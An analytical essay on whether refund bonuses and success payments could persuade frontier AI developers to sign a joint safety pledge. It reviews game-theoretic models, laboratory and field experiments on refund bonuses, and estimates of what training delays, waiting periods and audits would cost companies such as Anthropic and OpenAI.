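Fudenberg and Koh's model has no funder. In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops. The threat is weaker when a firm can hide its internal models for longer, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Beyond a certain delay, the firms can no longer sustain pacing unless the risk is high. A refund bonus would not help, because a firm that cheats in secret does so after the pledge has taken effect.

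### Developers outside the pledge

All three cases assume that the five developers are the only ones that matter. A competitor that the funder cannot invite makes the pledge less valuable and may also make it more expensive to keep. *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) includes an example in which a government can offer incentives to a domestic firm but has no authority over a foreign one. When the domestic firm cuts back, the foreign firm has a reason to expand. In the simplest textbook model of two firms choosing how much to produce, the foreign firm increases its output by half the amount that the domestic firm cuts.

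Suppose an outsider reduces V in the first case from 60 to 45. Each signer then loses from the pledge, so the funder must add a success payment of just over 6 for each signer. If the outsider also takes enough customers to raise S from 50 to 55, the payment must exceed 11. The funder then pays more than $55 billion in total when all five sign, whereas the first case needed only a token bonus.

Even within one group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, there is disagreement about how much Chinese developers reduce the value of an American pledge. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Lifland (2026) later argued, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that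 making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

The two arguments are compatible. An American pledge may have some value (the second argument), but it would probably achieve much less than a worldwide pledge (the first). The funder mainly needs to know whether V is still above S for each company it invites.

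### Developers of unequal size

Under a unanimity rule, the funder can treat each developer separately. It needs to offer a refund bonus that exceeds the highest cost of signing, and to make success payments only to developers that would lose from the pledge. If four developers value the pledge at 60 and the fifth at 30, with the other figures unchanged, a success payment of just over 21 to the fifth is enough. The other four might resent this, or claim that they would lose too.

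A developer that is behind may be likelier to need a bonus than the leader, because it has more to gain from racing while its rivals wait, even though the leader has a lead to protect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries and gives a formula for how bad a catastrophe must be before the frontrunner will pause alongside its rival. That threshold depends on the frontrunner's chance of losing.

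For example, suppose that the winner gets a prize and the loser nothing, that racing ends in catastrophe 10 percent of the time, and that a player who races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by about 2.7. A frontrunner with a 70 percent chance of winning will pause alongside its rival if a catastrophe would cost it at least 0.9 times the value of the prize. For a player with a 30 percent chance, the threshold is 3.4 times the prize. The frontrunner would pause alone only if a catastrophe would cost it more than 3.6 times the prize, so if the cost is between 0.9 and 3.6 times the prize, it would join a pause but not begin one.

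In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower likewise races until it catches up. The leader waits for it or, if safety research is too far behind, keeps racing. A pledge that stops everyone at their current position may therefore appeal more to the leader than to the followers. Letting the followers catch up first would make the pledge easier for them to sign and harder for the leader.

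If the funder must persuade developers one at a time, economists give different answers about whom to approach first, depending on what the developers are jointly producing. Chan found that for a public good, the principal should begin with the agent who values it least and make that agent an offer worth accepting whatever the others do. The size of each agent's contribution does not affect the order. In Halac's example of a firm raising money from two investors, the firm should give the larger investor the better terms. If it offers 15 percent to an investor with two units of capital and 10 percent to one with a single unit, it pays 0.4 in total. If it secures the smaller investor first, it pays 0.5. A safer world is a public good, so Chan's result is the better guide here.

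Developers could also make promises of different sizes, depending on how much they value the pledge. The shared bonus pool that Zubrickas proposed in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* can lead each person to contribute in proportion to what the project is worth to them. A developer that valued the pledge twice as much as another might then delay its next model for twice as long. Cason and colleagues note that this result holds only if the project's total value to the group is certain.

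The pool must still not exceed the project's net value, as Cason and Zubrickas (2017) note in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*. If we ignore the costs of signing, that value is 50 in the first case and minus 100 in the second, so no pool can meet the condition in the second case.

### When nobody knows what the pledge is worth

Developers do not know V, and estimates of how much time a given pledge would gain vary widely. Amodei hoped that pacing could gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities, and proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has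 adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because developers continue their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

A stricter proposal would limit the share of computing power that developers spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (runaway improvement driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year. They thought a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should use the time to set up something more durable. They wrote for the AI Futures Project, so their estimate is not independent of Gould and Bostock's.

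If a year's delay were worth 60 to a developer, and shorter delays proportionally less, the 60-day wait would be worth about 21 and the 14-day wait about 6. Developers also give up less during a shorter wait, so the shorter pledges might still be worth signing. But a developer could easily misjudge V by a factor of three, which is more than the difference between the year's delay and the 60-day wait.

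Uncertainty about V does not by itself change the bonus needed to persuade a developer that cares only about the average outcome. Such a developer treats an even chance that V is 20 or 100 the same as a certain V of 60. The funder, however, does not know whether a token bonus will be enough. It could find out by offering one. If the pledge failed, the funder would owe at most four small bonuses and would learn who had refused.

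Tabarrok suggested that the results of a failed first round could help to design a better second one, but left open how people would behave in the first round if they expected a second. A developer that expected the funder to return with a success payment might refuse a pledge that it wanted. The funder could discourage this by announcing in advance that it will make only one offer, provided that developers believe the announcement.

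### Cautious boards

Tabarrok also assumed that people are risk neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average result. Company boards may be more cautious. In the second case, a bonus of 190 offers a developer a 10 percent chance of gaining 189 and a 90 percent chance of losing 21. The average result is zero, but few boards would want to explain the likely loss to their shareholders. If a board gave losses twice the weight of gains, the bonus would have to rise from 190 to 379, and the bonus for an even chance would have to rise from 22 to 43.

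A developer's caution doesn't change the bonus it needs in the first case. Signing leaves it better off whether or not the others sign, so signing isn't a gamble compared with refusing. Success payments that make signing dominant have the same advantage, which is another reason to prefer them to very large refund bonuses. A cautious board might also value the pledge more, because the pledge reduces the chance of a disaster that could destroy the company.

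### Leaders who care about more than profit

The amounts so far are for developers who care only about money. A chief executive who also cares about the rest of the world will value the pledge more. In the second case, a chief executive who thought the public benefit was worth giving up $21 billion of the company's money would need no success payment. Fudenberg and Koh similarly note that pacing would be easier to sustain in their model if firms took the harm to society into account.

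Anthropic's delay in training its next model is some evidence for such motives. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, and no agreement required competitors to delay too. But a company that cared only about profit might also have waited if it feared an accident would cost it more than the delay.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If restraint reassures shareholders, the costs of signing and complying may be lower than developers fear. But this was only one morning's trading, and Amodei had called in the same essay for a law to slow down all frontier developers, so investors may have been reacting to the prospect of a law rather than to the delay.

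Concern for the world can also make a leader less willing to sign. An executive who believes their company is the most careful developer may think that losing the lead would make everyone less safe, and will see that as another reason not to comply. A refund bonus does not change this belief. Better ways to check that rivals are complying might change it, and so might terms that let the company keep its lead.

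## What experiments with refund bonuses have found

In most laboratory experiments, refund bonuses made groups more likely to reach their targets, although many groups still failed. Tabarrok ran several of these experiments with the economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, and concluded in the *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* that refund bonuses work. The players were mostly students, who typically earned about $25 for an hour or so. A small field trial in which households gave real money found no clear effect.

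### Why groups fail even when people respond to the bonus

The first experiment on refund bonuses, published in 2017, tested Zubrickas's design, in which bonuses are proportional to contributions. Cason and Zubrickas found that people responded to the bonus as the theory predicts, but with systematic deviations. These fitted a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and are less likely to make a mistake the more money it would lose them.

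*Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) summarized the same experiment less favorably, reporting that bonuses brought no significant improvement over plain refunds except in some special environments and periods. Both accounts can be right, because a group can fail when several people give slightly too little, even if the bonus persuaded all of them to give more.

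A developer either signs or doesn't, so none can fall slightly short, but under a unanimity rule one mistaken refusal makes the pledge fail. If each of five developers independently has a 90 percent chance of signing, all five sign only 59 percent of the time. If each has a 99 percent chance, all five sign 95 percent of the time.

People rarely choose badly when the better choice is obvious. In *Signaling Quality*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) found that players who knew for certain that a project was bad invested in it in only 17 of 1,421 cases. A funder should therefore keep the terms simple enough for a board to see quickly why signing is better.

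### A crowdfunding platform in the laboratory

In 2019 Cason and Zubrickas published an experiment on a laboratory version of a crowdfunding website. They varied the number of projects seeking money and paid a bonus on contributions made at any time before the deadline. In 2021 Cason and colleagues tested new kinds of bonus on a similar platform. They also reused data from 80 of the earlier subjects, out of 280 in total, so the two experiments are not independent evidence.

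In the 2021 experiment, each group of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately valued the project at between 20 and 100, with every value equally likely. Students could contribute as often as they liked but could not take money back, and they could see everyone's contributions. They could fund two projects with different bonus rules at the same time. Sessions lasted 20 or 30 rounds. Fifty experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so the target was worth $6.

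Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, well above the target. The main bonus was 20 percent of each person's offer, so a group that narrowly missed the target received almost 60 in bonuses. This was well under the project's net value, as the theory requires.

The table shows the results in experimental dollars. The last column averages over all campaigns, including successful ones, which paid no bonuses.

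| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns that reached the target | Average shortfall of failed campaigns | Average bonuses per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
| 20% of contributions made at any time | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% of contributions made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |
| 10% of contributions made in the first minute | 49% | 58 | 9 |
| 3 for anyone who gave at least 30 | 50% | 35 | 10 |
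| 6 for anyone who gave at least 30 | 63% | 37 | 15 |
| 6 for the first five people who gave at least 30 | 48% | 41 | 16 |
| 6 for the first five people who gave at least 50 | 56% | 36 | 9 |

The 20 percent bonus available at any time raised the success rate by 17 percentage points. Groups that failed also came closer to their targets, as one would expect if bonuses eliminate the equilibrium in which people hardly try. In failed groups, 22 percent of members gave nothing when there was no bonus, compared with 8 percent when there was one.

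Four in ten campaigns with this bonus still failed, apparently because people waited too long. A campaign is close to succeeding once the amount still needed is so small that one person would gain by supplying it alone. With the bonus, 94 percent of campaigns reached that point, compared with 65 percent without it. But half of those that reached it took at least 110 of the 120 seconds, which left little time for anyone to supply the rest. Damle and colleagues had warned of such a last-minute rush.

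Under every rule, the success rate fell by about one percentage point per round as players increasingly waited for others to contribute first.

### Paying only early contributors

Limiting the 20 percent bonus to the first minute led people to contribute earlier. Half of the campaigns that reached the nearly safe point did so within 58 seconds, and the overall success rate was 67.0 percent, compared with 43.5 percent without a bonus. People kept giving after the first minute, even though they could no longer earn a bonus. Cason and colleagues think that many people cooperate only if they see others doing so, and that a strong start reassures them.

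The early bonus cost the funder less than the bonus paid at any time. An average failed campaign cost about 39 in early bonuses, compared with 54 when all contributions counted. Fewer campaigns also failed with the early bonus, but the difference was not significant.

Reserving a bonus of 6 for the first five contributors was less successful than offering it to everyone who gave at least 30. Once five people have qualified, nobody else can earn the bonus. Only four groups tried each design, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the results suggest that a funder should reward all signatures received by a certain date rather than only the first few.

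The size of the bonus also mattered. Bonuses of about 10 percent raised the success rate by only five or six percentage points. The token bonus that theory recommends when every developer is known to want the pledge may therefore be too small in practice. In the experiment, though, people knew only how much they themselves valued the project and could contribute any amount, which made it harder for a small bonus to work.

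### Projects that are barely worth their cost

All the projects on Cason's platform were clearly worthwhile, but Liu and colleagues also tested less attractive ones. Their wider aim was to pay farmers to delay cutting hay so that grassland birds could nest. In the laboratory, they gave students invented values for such a public good.

Groups of five to seven students could fund up to six units of the good in each of 15 rounds. Each unit cost 10 per group member. Students valued the first unit at between 15 and 25 and each later unit at less, falling to between 5 and 15 for the sixth. In the most successful versions, anyone who had offered at least 14 toward the first unit that went unfunded got their offer back plus a bonus of 14. This bonus equaled the smallest qualifying offer, whereas Cason's was a fifth of the offer.

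The table compares groups that had no bonus with the best result for a bonus of 14.

| Unit | Average value divided by cost | Success without a bonus | Success with a bonus of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 80% | 95% |
| Second | 1.8 | 53% | 77% |
| Third | 1.6 | 13% | 45% |
| Fourth | 1.4 | 1% | 13% |
| Fifth | 1.2 | 0% | 5% |
| Sixth | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for the third unit. The figures in the table fit its conclusion that bonuses helped most when the good was moderately valuable.

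The bonus worked partly because people had to offer at least 14 to qualify for it, which gave them a figure to aim for. A group of five needed 50 to fund the unit, so four offers of 14 were enough. More than a third of all offers under this bonus were exactly 14.

Four of the five bonus schemes lost money for the bonus payer. The fifth, which offered a bonus of 14 on only the first three units, roughly broke even and raised the group's total gain from 44 to 63 percent of the possible maximum.

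In the earlier example of five developers that all want the pledge, V is 60 and S is 50, so the pledge is worth 1.2 times what it costs, like the fifth unit. It would not necessarily fail 95 percent of the time, though, because every developer would gain from it, whereas some students valued the fifth unit at less than an equal share of its cost. The experiment does show that success is much harder when the average person gains only a little and some would lose.

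### When holding out pays more

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested a situation closer to commercial rivalry in a 2026 experiment on property deals. In each round, each player decided whether to accept an offer for an asset they owned. The sale went through only if enough owners accepted, and an owner who refused could earn more than those who sold. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma because everyone wants enough people to volunteer but prefers not to be one of them.

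By the second half of the sessions, owners who could earn a refund bonus made 35 percent more sales than those who could not. They also met the threshold nearly twice as often, according to the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution. This is the most encouraging result for a pledge that needs only four of five signatures, because it suggests that a bonus can help even when staying out is tempting. The result is consistent with theory if players choose at random whether to accept, since a bonus makes each more likely to do so.

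However, an owner who held out did not take customers from the others, as a developer outside a pledge would.

### What the offer of a bonus reveals

People can also learn something about a project from the bonus it offers. In the signaling experiment, Cason and colleagues had 168 students take turns as entrepreneurs and investors. Each project had two potential investors and needed money from both, and the entrepreneur knew whether it was good or bad. An investor could earn $3 from a good project, lose $1 on a bad one, or take a safe return of $1.50. After 20 rounds without bonuses, the students played 40 rounds in which some projects paid a $1 bonus to anyone who had invested alone.

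Good projects were funded 17.5 percent of the time when a computer assigned the bonuses at random, and 45.9 percent of the time when entrepreneurs chose whether to offer a bonus from their own money. Entrepreneurs offered bonuses for 70 percent of good projects and 31 percent of bad ones, because they were less likely to have to pay if the project was good. Investors understood this and trusted a voluntary bonus more than a random one.

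A funder that had privately asked all the developers about their intentions could send a similar signal. By risking a large sum, it would show each developer that it expected the others to sign. This would work only if the funder knew more than the developers did.

Bonuses also drew investors into bad projects. Even when assigned at random, a bonus raised the success rate of bad projects from 6 to 21 percent. A developer that is unsure what a pledge is worth could make the same mistake.

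### Refunds and bonuses outside the laboratory

Refunds sometimes help even without a bonus. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, asked 3,000 households to donate to a university campaign and found that promising to return the money if the campaign failed increased donations.

*No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025), an experiment from Williams College, found that refunds had little effect. In the game, every contribution did some good, and reaching a threshold brought an extra benefit. Almost all groups reached the threshold. Automatic refunds increased contributions only slightly, and refunds that people could choose to take afterwards worked relatively poorly. The experiment did not test bonuses, but its result suggests a limit on them. A bonus cannot do much for groups that would succeed anyway, though AI developers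 have not yet shown that they would.

Liu and colleagues ran a field experiment with refund bonuses in the spring of 2014. They mailed 2,000 letters to households in Rhode Island, asking for money to protect the nests of bobolinks, a declining songbird, on a ten-acre hayfield. About a quarter of the letters were undeliverable. Some letters promised donors a full refund plus a bonus of $20 or $40 if the appeal failed. Sixty-six people gave $4,377 in total, while protecting a field cost around $5,000 a year.

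Among households asked for at least $40, about 5 percent donated when offered no bonus, 6 percent when offered a $20 bonus and 5 percent when offered a $40 bonus. Among those asked for at least $60, about 3 percent donated when offered no bonus and 2 percent when offered a $40 bonus. Each group contained about 300 households, so each difference amounts to a few donors. The trial was too small to detect a modest effect in either direction.

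Some residents told the researchers that they had not expected the offer, and Liu and colleagues thought people might wonder why a charity would pay its donors. They suggested presenting the bonus as a patron's way of thanking people for trying.

According to a comment on *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem*, the top response to another real campaign, the Berkeley House Dinner Project, called it a scam, and the next one said it was surely illegal. Free money from a stranger does look like a trick, but two responses don't show how common this suspicion was.

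### How far the results apply to frontier developers

Trust was not a problem in the laboratory experiments, because students collected their cash as they left. Developers would have to believe that a funder could pay billions of dollars, perhaps months later. But unlike the households that received letters about songbirds, developers have lawyers who can read a contract and check that the money exists. If the funder sets the money aside in advance, trust need not be much of a problem for developers either.

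Developers have more at stake than students playing for a few dollars, so they should be more careful. If so, a bonus that makes signing the better choice should work more reliably on them, but they would also be better at spotting a pledge that would cost them more than it was worth. Students sometimes cooperated more than theory predicts. In the signaling experiment, they invested 59 percent of the time in projects with random bonuses, although the safe return was better on average. A funder can't rely on a company's board to make the same mistake.

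Developers are also few, know one another and can take weeks to decide. Many laboratory groups failed in the last seconds of a two-minute round, when nobody could tell who would contribute the remaining amount. Five companies that can talk to one another, as far as antitrust law allows, should coordinate better. But talking might let them agree without any bonus, and it would also make collusion easier.

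The results look too optimistic for AI developers, who face rivalry and uncertainty. In these experiments, nobody who stayed out took business from those who joined. Players in the crowdfunding experiments also knew exactly what success was worth to them, while developers can only guess at V. The signaling experiment is closest to the developers' situation, because its investors did not know whether a project was good. In that experiment, few projects without a bonus got funding, whatever their quality.

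It is hard to tell from these results how large a bonus should be. If a developer would lose $50 billion by complying, a bonus in the same proportion as Cason's 20 percent would be $10 billion. In the earlier example, the bonus required in theory was just over $1 billion. The experiments don't show which figure is closer to the right size, because none of them tested the case most favorable in theory, where several players all know that everyone would gain, the agreement requires unanimity, and the bonus makes signing the dominant strategy. The signaling experiment required both investors to join, but its $1 bonus was smaller than the safe return, so investing was not a dominant strategy.

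Before promising any developer a billion dollars, a funder could run the missing test by having groups of five play the unanimity game with bonuses of different sizes. In some games, a player who stayed out would take money from the others. The 280 students in the 2021 experiment earned about $7,350 in total, and a similar sum would pay for many such groups.

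## What a safety pledge would cost each developer

The cost of complying (S) has so far been an invented figure. For a developer worth as much as Anthropic, it probably ranges from about $100 million for publishing a safety framework to as much as $100 billion for a six-month pause. A safety framework explains which dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond to them. The table gives rough estimates, assuming the developer's main rivals comply too.

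| Pledge | Cost to a developer worth $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | About $0.1 billion |
| Outside audits | About $1 billion |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | $6 billion to $17 billion |
| Six-week delay in training the next model | $1 billion to $25 billion |
| Six-month pause in all work on more capable models | $41 billion to $106 billion |

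The first two estimates are guesses about staff time and fees. The other three are calculations of how much market value the developer would lose if its profits arrived later.

### How much value a delay destroys

Investors value a company by the profits they expect from it, and they count later profits for less. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $110 next year is worth $100 today. If a delay of t years postpones everything a company will ever earn and spend, a company worth W loses:

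W × (1 − 1 / 1.10^t)

A six-week delay costs about 1.1 percent of the company's value, and a six-month delay costs about 4.7 percent. The next table applies these rates to four companies. SpaceX is included because it owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Company | Value | Date | Six-week delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | November 19, 2026 | $19 billion | $81 billion |
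| OpenAI, at its last completed funding round | $730 billion | Before September 2026 | $8 billion | $34 billion |
| OpenAI, at the value it was seeking | $1.5 trillion | September 2026 | $16 billion | $70 billion |
| SpaceX, including its rockets | $1.95 trillion | November 19, 2026 | $21 billion | $91 billion |
| Microsoft, including all its other products | $3.8 trillion | November 19, 2026 | $41 billion | $177 billion |

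The values for Anthropic, SpaceX and Microsoft come from ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), published the day Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) valued Anthropic at just over $1.3 trillion that day, probably using a different share count. Before the sale, the top of the planned price range implied a value of about $1.4 trillion, or about $1 trillion without stock options and restricted shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*).

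OpenAI is still a private company, so its value depends on what investors will pay for a stake. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reported that investors had offered to buy in at a valuation of $1.2 trillion and that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. It was valued at $730 billion in its previous round.

The costs in the SpaceX and Microsoft rows are too high for a safety pledge because a pause in AI development would not delay rocket launches or office software sales. For every $100 billion of a company's value that depends on new AI models, a six-week delay costs $1.1 billion and a six-month delay costs $4.7 billion. If new AI models accounted for a quarter of Microsoft's value, a six-month delay would cost it $44 billion instead of $177 billion. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, earn most of their money from advertising,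 so the same calculation applies to them. Searches found no valuations for those two from the same weeks, and no reliable way to separate the AI business of any of the larger companies from the rest.

The results also depend on the discount rate. A six-month delay would cost Anthropic $42 billion at a 5 percent rate and $118 billion at 15 percent.

### Sales that continue during a delay

Anthropic would go on selling its existing models during a six-month pause, but the $81 billion estimate treats the pause as if the company closed. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) pointed out that the company's recent training delay did not affect the availability of its current models. If existing models accounted for half of the company's value, a six-month pause would cost $41 billion.

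Half may be too generous. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that its revenue was about $81 billion a year as of October 31, up $10 billion in a month. Its market value on the first day of trading was almost 22 times that revenue, so investors were paying mostly for growth, and much of that growth depends on better models. If a six-week delay set growth back by six weeks, Anthropic would take in about $14 billion less over the following year. The actual loss would be smaller, because some of the growth comes from new customers for existing models.

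A harsher restriction earlier in the year seems to have done limited damage. In June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). Anthropic's revenue still grew 144 percent in the second quarter and another 47 percent in the third, to $16.96 billion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation*, 2026). Nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise. But if customers kept coming when Anthropic's best products were unavailable for almost three weeks, a short delay to a product they have never used is unlikely to drive many away.

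### Bills that continue too

The formula understates the cost of a delay because it postpones a company's spending along with its income. Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers $900.9 billion by 2045, mostly for computing, and they will expect the money whether or not it is training a new model. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

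Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. They can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The $81.3 billion raised in the main share sale would cover about one year of computing costs, according to Cirrone and Chu (2026) in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*. A company in this position could survive a six-month pause but would use up much of its reserve if sales also fell.

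If the payments are spread evenly within each period, the commitments are worth about $525 billion today at a 10 percent discount rate. If those payments stay on schedule while all of Anthropic's other spending and income are delayed, the cost of a six-week delay rises from $19 billion to $25 billion, and that of a six-month delay from $81 billion to $106 billion. These figures are close to a worst case, because the company could use the computers reserved for training to serve its existing customers.

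A long pause also gives developers that don't pause time to catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American developers paused, they would therefore lose at least half of their lead in six months, but much less in six weeks. If Chinese rivals then permanently took 5 percent of Anthropic's business, Anthropic would lose about another $83 billion, which is not included in the range given for a six-month pause.

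### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's own delay is a useful check on these sums. The company announced on November 30 that it would move pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic said it might extend the delay if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

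The formula gives a cost of $19 billion for six weeks, but the delay may have cost Anthropic much less because research continued. Lifland reported that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, although he thought this was slightly too low. If Anthropic's profits were delayed by the same amount, the cost would be between $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion.

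Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland were considering different effects, since the next model may reach customers six weeks late even if AI progress as a whole hardly slows. For a company whose business customers can switch supplier at any time, the release date may matter more than the date of a distant capability. That is why the range for a six-week delay is so wide.

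One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway, in which case the delay cost almost nothing. Another thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much during the autumn. If so, Anthropic was not slowing alone, and its experience is weaker evidence of what an isolated delay would cost.

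The delay was only part of what Anthropic gave up. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and Nolan reported that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Assuming each costs $2 million a year to employ, 100 of them cost $200 million a year. That is a minimum estimate, because their work on new models was presumably worth more to the company than their pay.

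### Why a 14-day wait could cost more than six weeks

Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research on making future models more capable, so the company can still sell a new model during the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a critic of the company, called the promise hopelessly inadequate.

Even so, the wait could cost more than the six-week training delay because it would apply to one model after another. Lifland's median estimate is that if Anthropic kept to the wait as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. At Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, those delays would cost $6 billion and $13 billion, and the 37-day delay to superintelligence that Gould and Bostock found would cost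 $17 billion.

Häggström supposed there might be six more generations of Anthropic's models before AI reached extreme capabilities. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but the longest of these forecast delays is less than half that, because research would continue during the waits.

A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to impose, would be a more serious restraint. Lifland expects it to delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. That would cost Anthropic between $28 billion and $68 billion. The earlier examples with five developers used an S of $50 billion, which falls within this range.

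All these figures assume that a company's profits are delayed by as long as its milestones are. Anthropic's profits could be delayed by less if customers were slow to adopt each new model anyway, because its sales would then depend less on how quickly the next one arrived.

### Frameworks and audits

Publishing a safety framework costs little. If five employees worked on it full time at $2 million a year each, it would cost $10 million a year. Continued forever, that has a present value of $100 million at a 10 percent discount rate. Five employees is probably too many for a document that changes only occasionally.

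Outside audits take more work because auditors need access to models, records and staff. If 25 employees worked with the auditors full time and the auditors charged $50 million a year, the audits would cost $100 million a year in total, which has a present value of $1 billion. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $100 million roughly every 13 hours.

The figure could be several times too high or too low and would still be tiny compared with the cost of a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to give outside evaluators access, so a pledge on audits would add little to what they expect to spend.

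An audit becomes expensive when the auditor can delay the release of a new model. Delaying all the profits of a $1.75 trillion company by one week costs it about $3.2 billion, more than three times the assumed cost of the audits. Developers would therefore care who chooses the auditor and how long an audit may take. A funder could make the pledge easier to sign by setting a deadline for each audit, though a short deadline would give the auditor less time to find problems.

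### The extra cost of slowing alone

A developer that slows down alone receives its profits later and also loses some of them to rivals. Each 1 percent of its business that Anthropic permanently lost would cost it about $17.5 billion, nearly as much as the formula gives for the whole six-week delay.

If Anthropic stopped all work on more capable models for six months while OpenAI and Google DeepMind continued, it would go from, say, three months ahead to three months behind. If it then permanently lost a tenth of its remaining value, the pause would cost it about $250 billion, roughly three times the $81 billion it would lose if everyone waited. The one-tenth is a guess. The true loss could be far smaller if customers are slow to switch, or larger if the leader can use its models to build the next ones faster.

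Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agreed that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but thought that at other times it does not.

An assurance contract removes most of the extra $170 billion or so, so a refund bonus or success payment has to reflect only what a developer would lose when its rivals comply too. A funder should be wary of a developer that asks for compensation based on what it would lose by pausing while its rivals continue.

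Rivals may still gain from a joint pledge if it restricts one developer more than another. A delay in training hurts a developer that was about to begin a new model more than one that has just finished training, so each would prefer a different start date. The funder could avoid a dispute over dates by requiring the same number of weeks of delay from every developer and letting each choose when to take them within, say, one year. But compliance would then be harder to check, and rivals would not all be waiting at once.

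### What it costs to sign

The cost of signing (e) is harder to estimate than the cost of complying, because no frontier developer has signed a conditional pledge that then failed to take effect. Apart from any legal risk, it consists mainly of management time and the reaction of investors.

The management time needed would cost relatively little. A month of negotiations by 20 senior people, with each person's time valued at $10 million a year, would cost about $17 million. Outside lawyers and public relations might double that.

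Investors could add far more, or nothing. The only recent evidence is that Anthropic's share price rose 7 or 8 percent on the morning it announced its delay, adding about $130 billion to its value. But Nolan noted rumors from the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, so some buyers may have been reacting to those.

Other news, however, suggests that investors expect some restraints to be costly even when they apply to every developer. The Straits Times reported that the Nasdaq had its worst day in 19 months on November 5 because investors feared that the Democrats' election gains would bring more scrutiny of AI. Any resulting law would have applied to all developers. But the investors were mainly worried about limits on building data centers, and most of the pledges considered here would not affect construction.

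Anthropic's share price is so volatile that nobody could tell if signing a pledge moved it by 1 percent. The shares fell by more than 10 percent on their second day of trading (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). By the following week they had dropped below their $83 offering price, according to Parekh. On December 4 they reached a record $124.17 and then fell 7.8 percent, all by 9:47 a.m., according to 每日经济新闻's news flash *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). That fall wiped out about $175 billion, nine times the estimated cost of a six-week delay.

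A fall in the share price also costs a company little if the price recovers before the company needs new money. It matters most when the company is selling new shares, as OpenAI was in November, when it was raising $30 billion. If signing a pledge had reduced the price investors would pay by 1 percent, OpenAI's existing owners would have lost about $300 million. A 5 percent reduction would have cost them about $1.5 billion.

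If one customer in a thousand left for good on hearing that Anthropic was willing to slow down, the company would lose about $1.75 billion. But signing could also attract customers and staff who care about safety, in which case the cost might be zero or negative.

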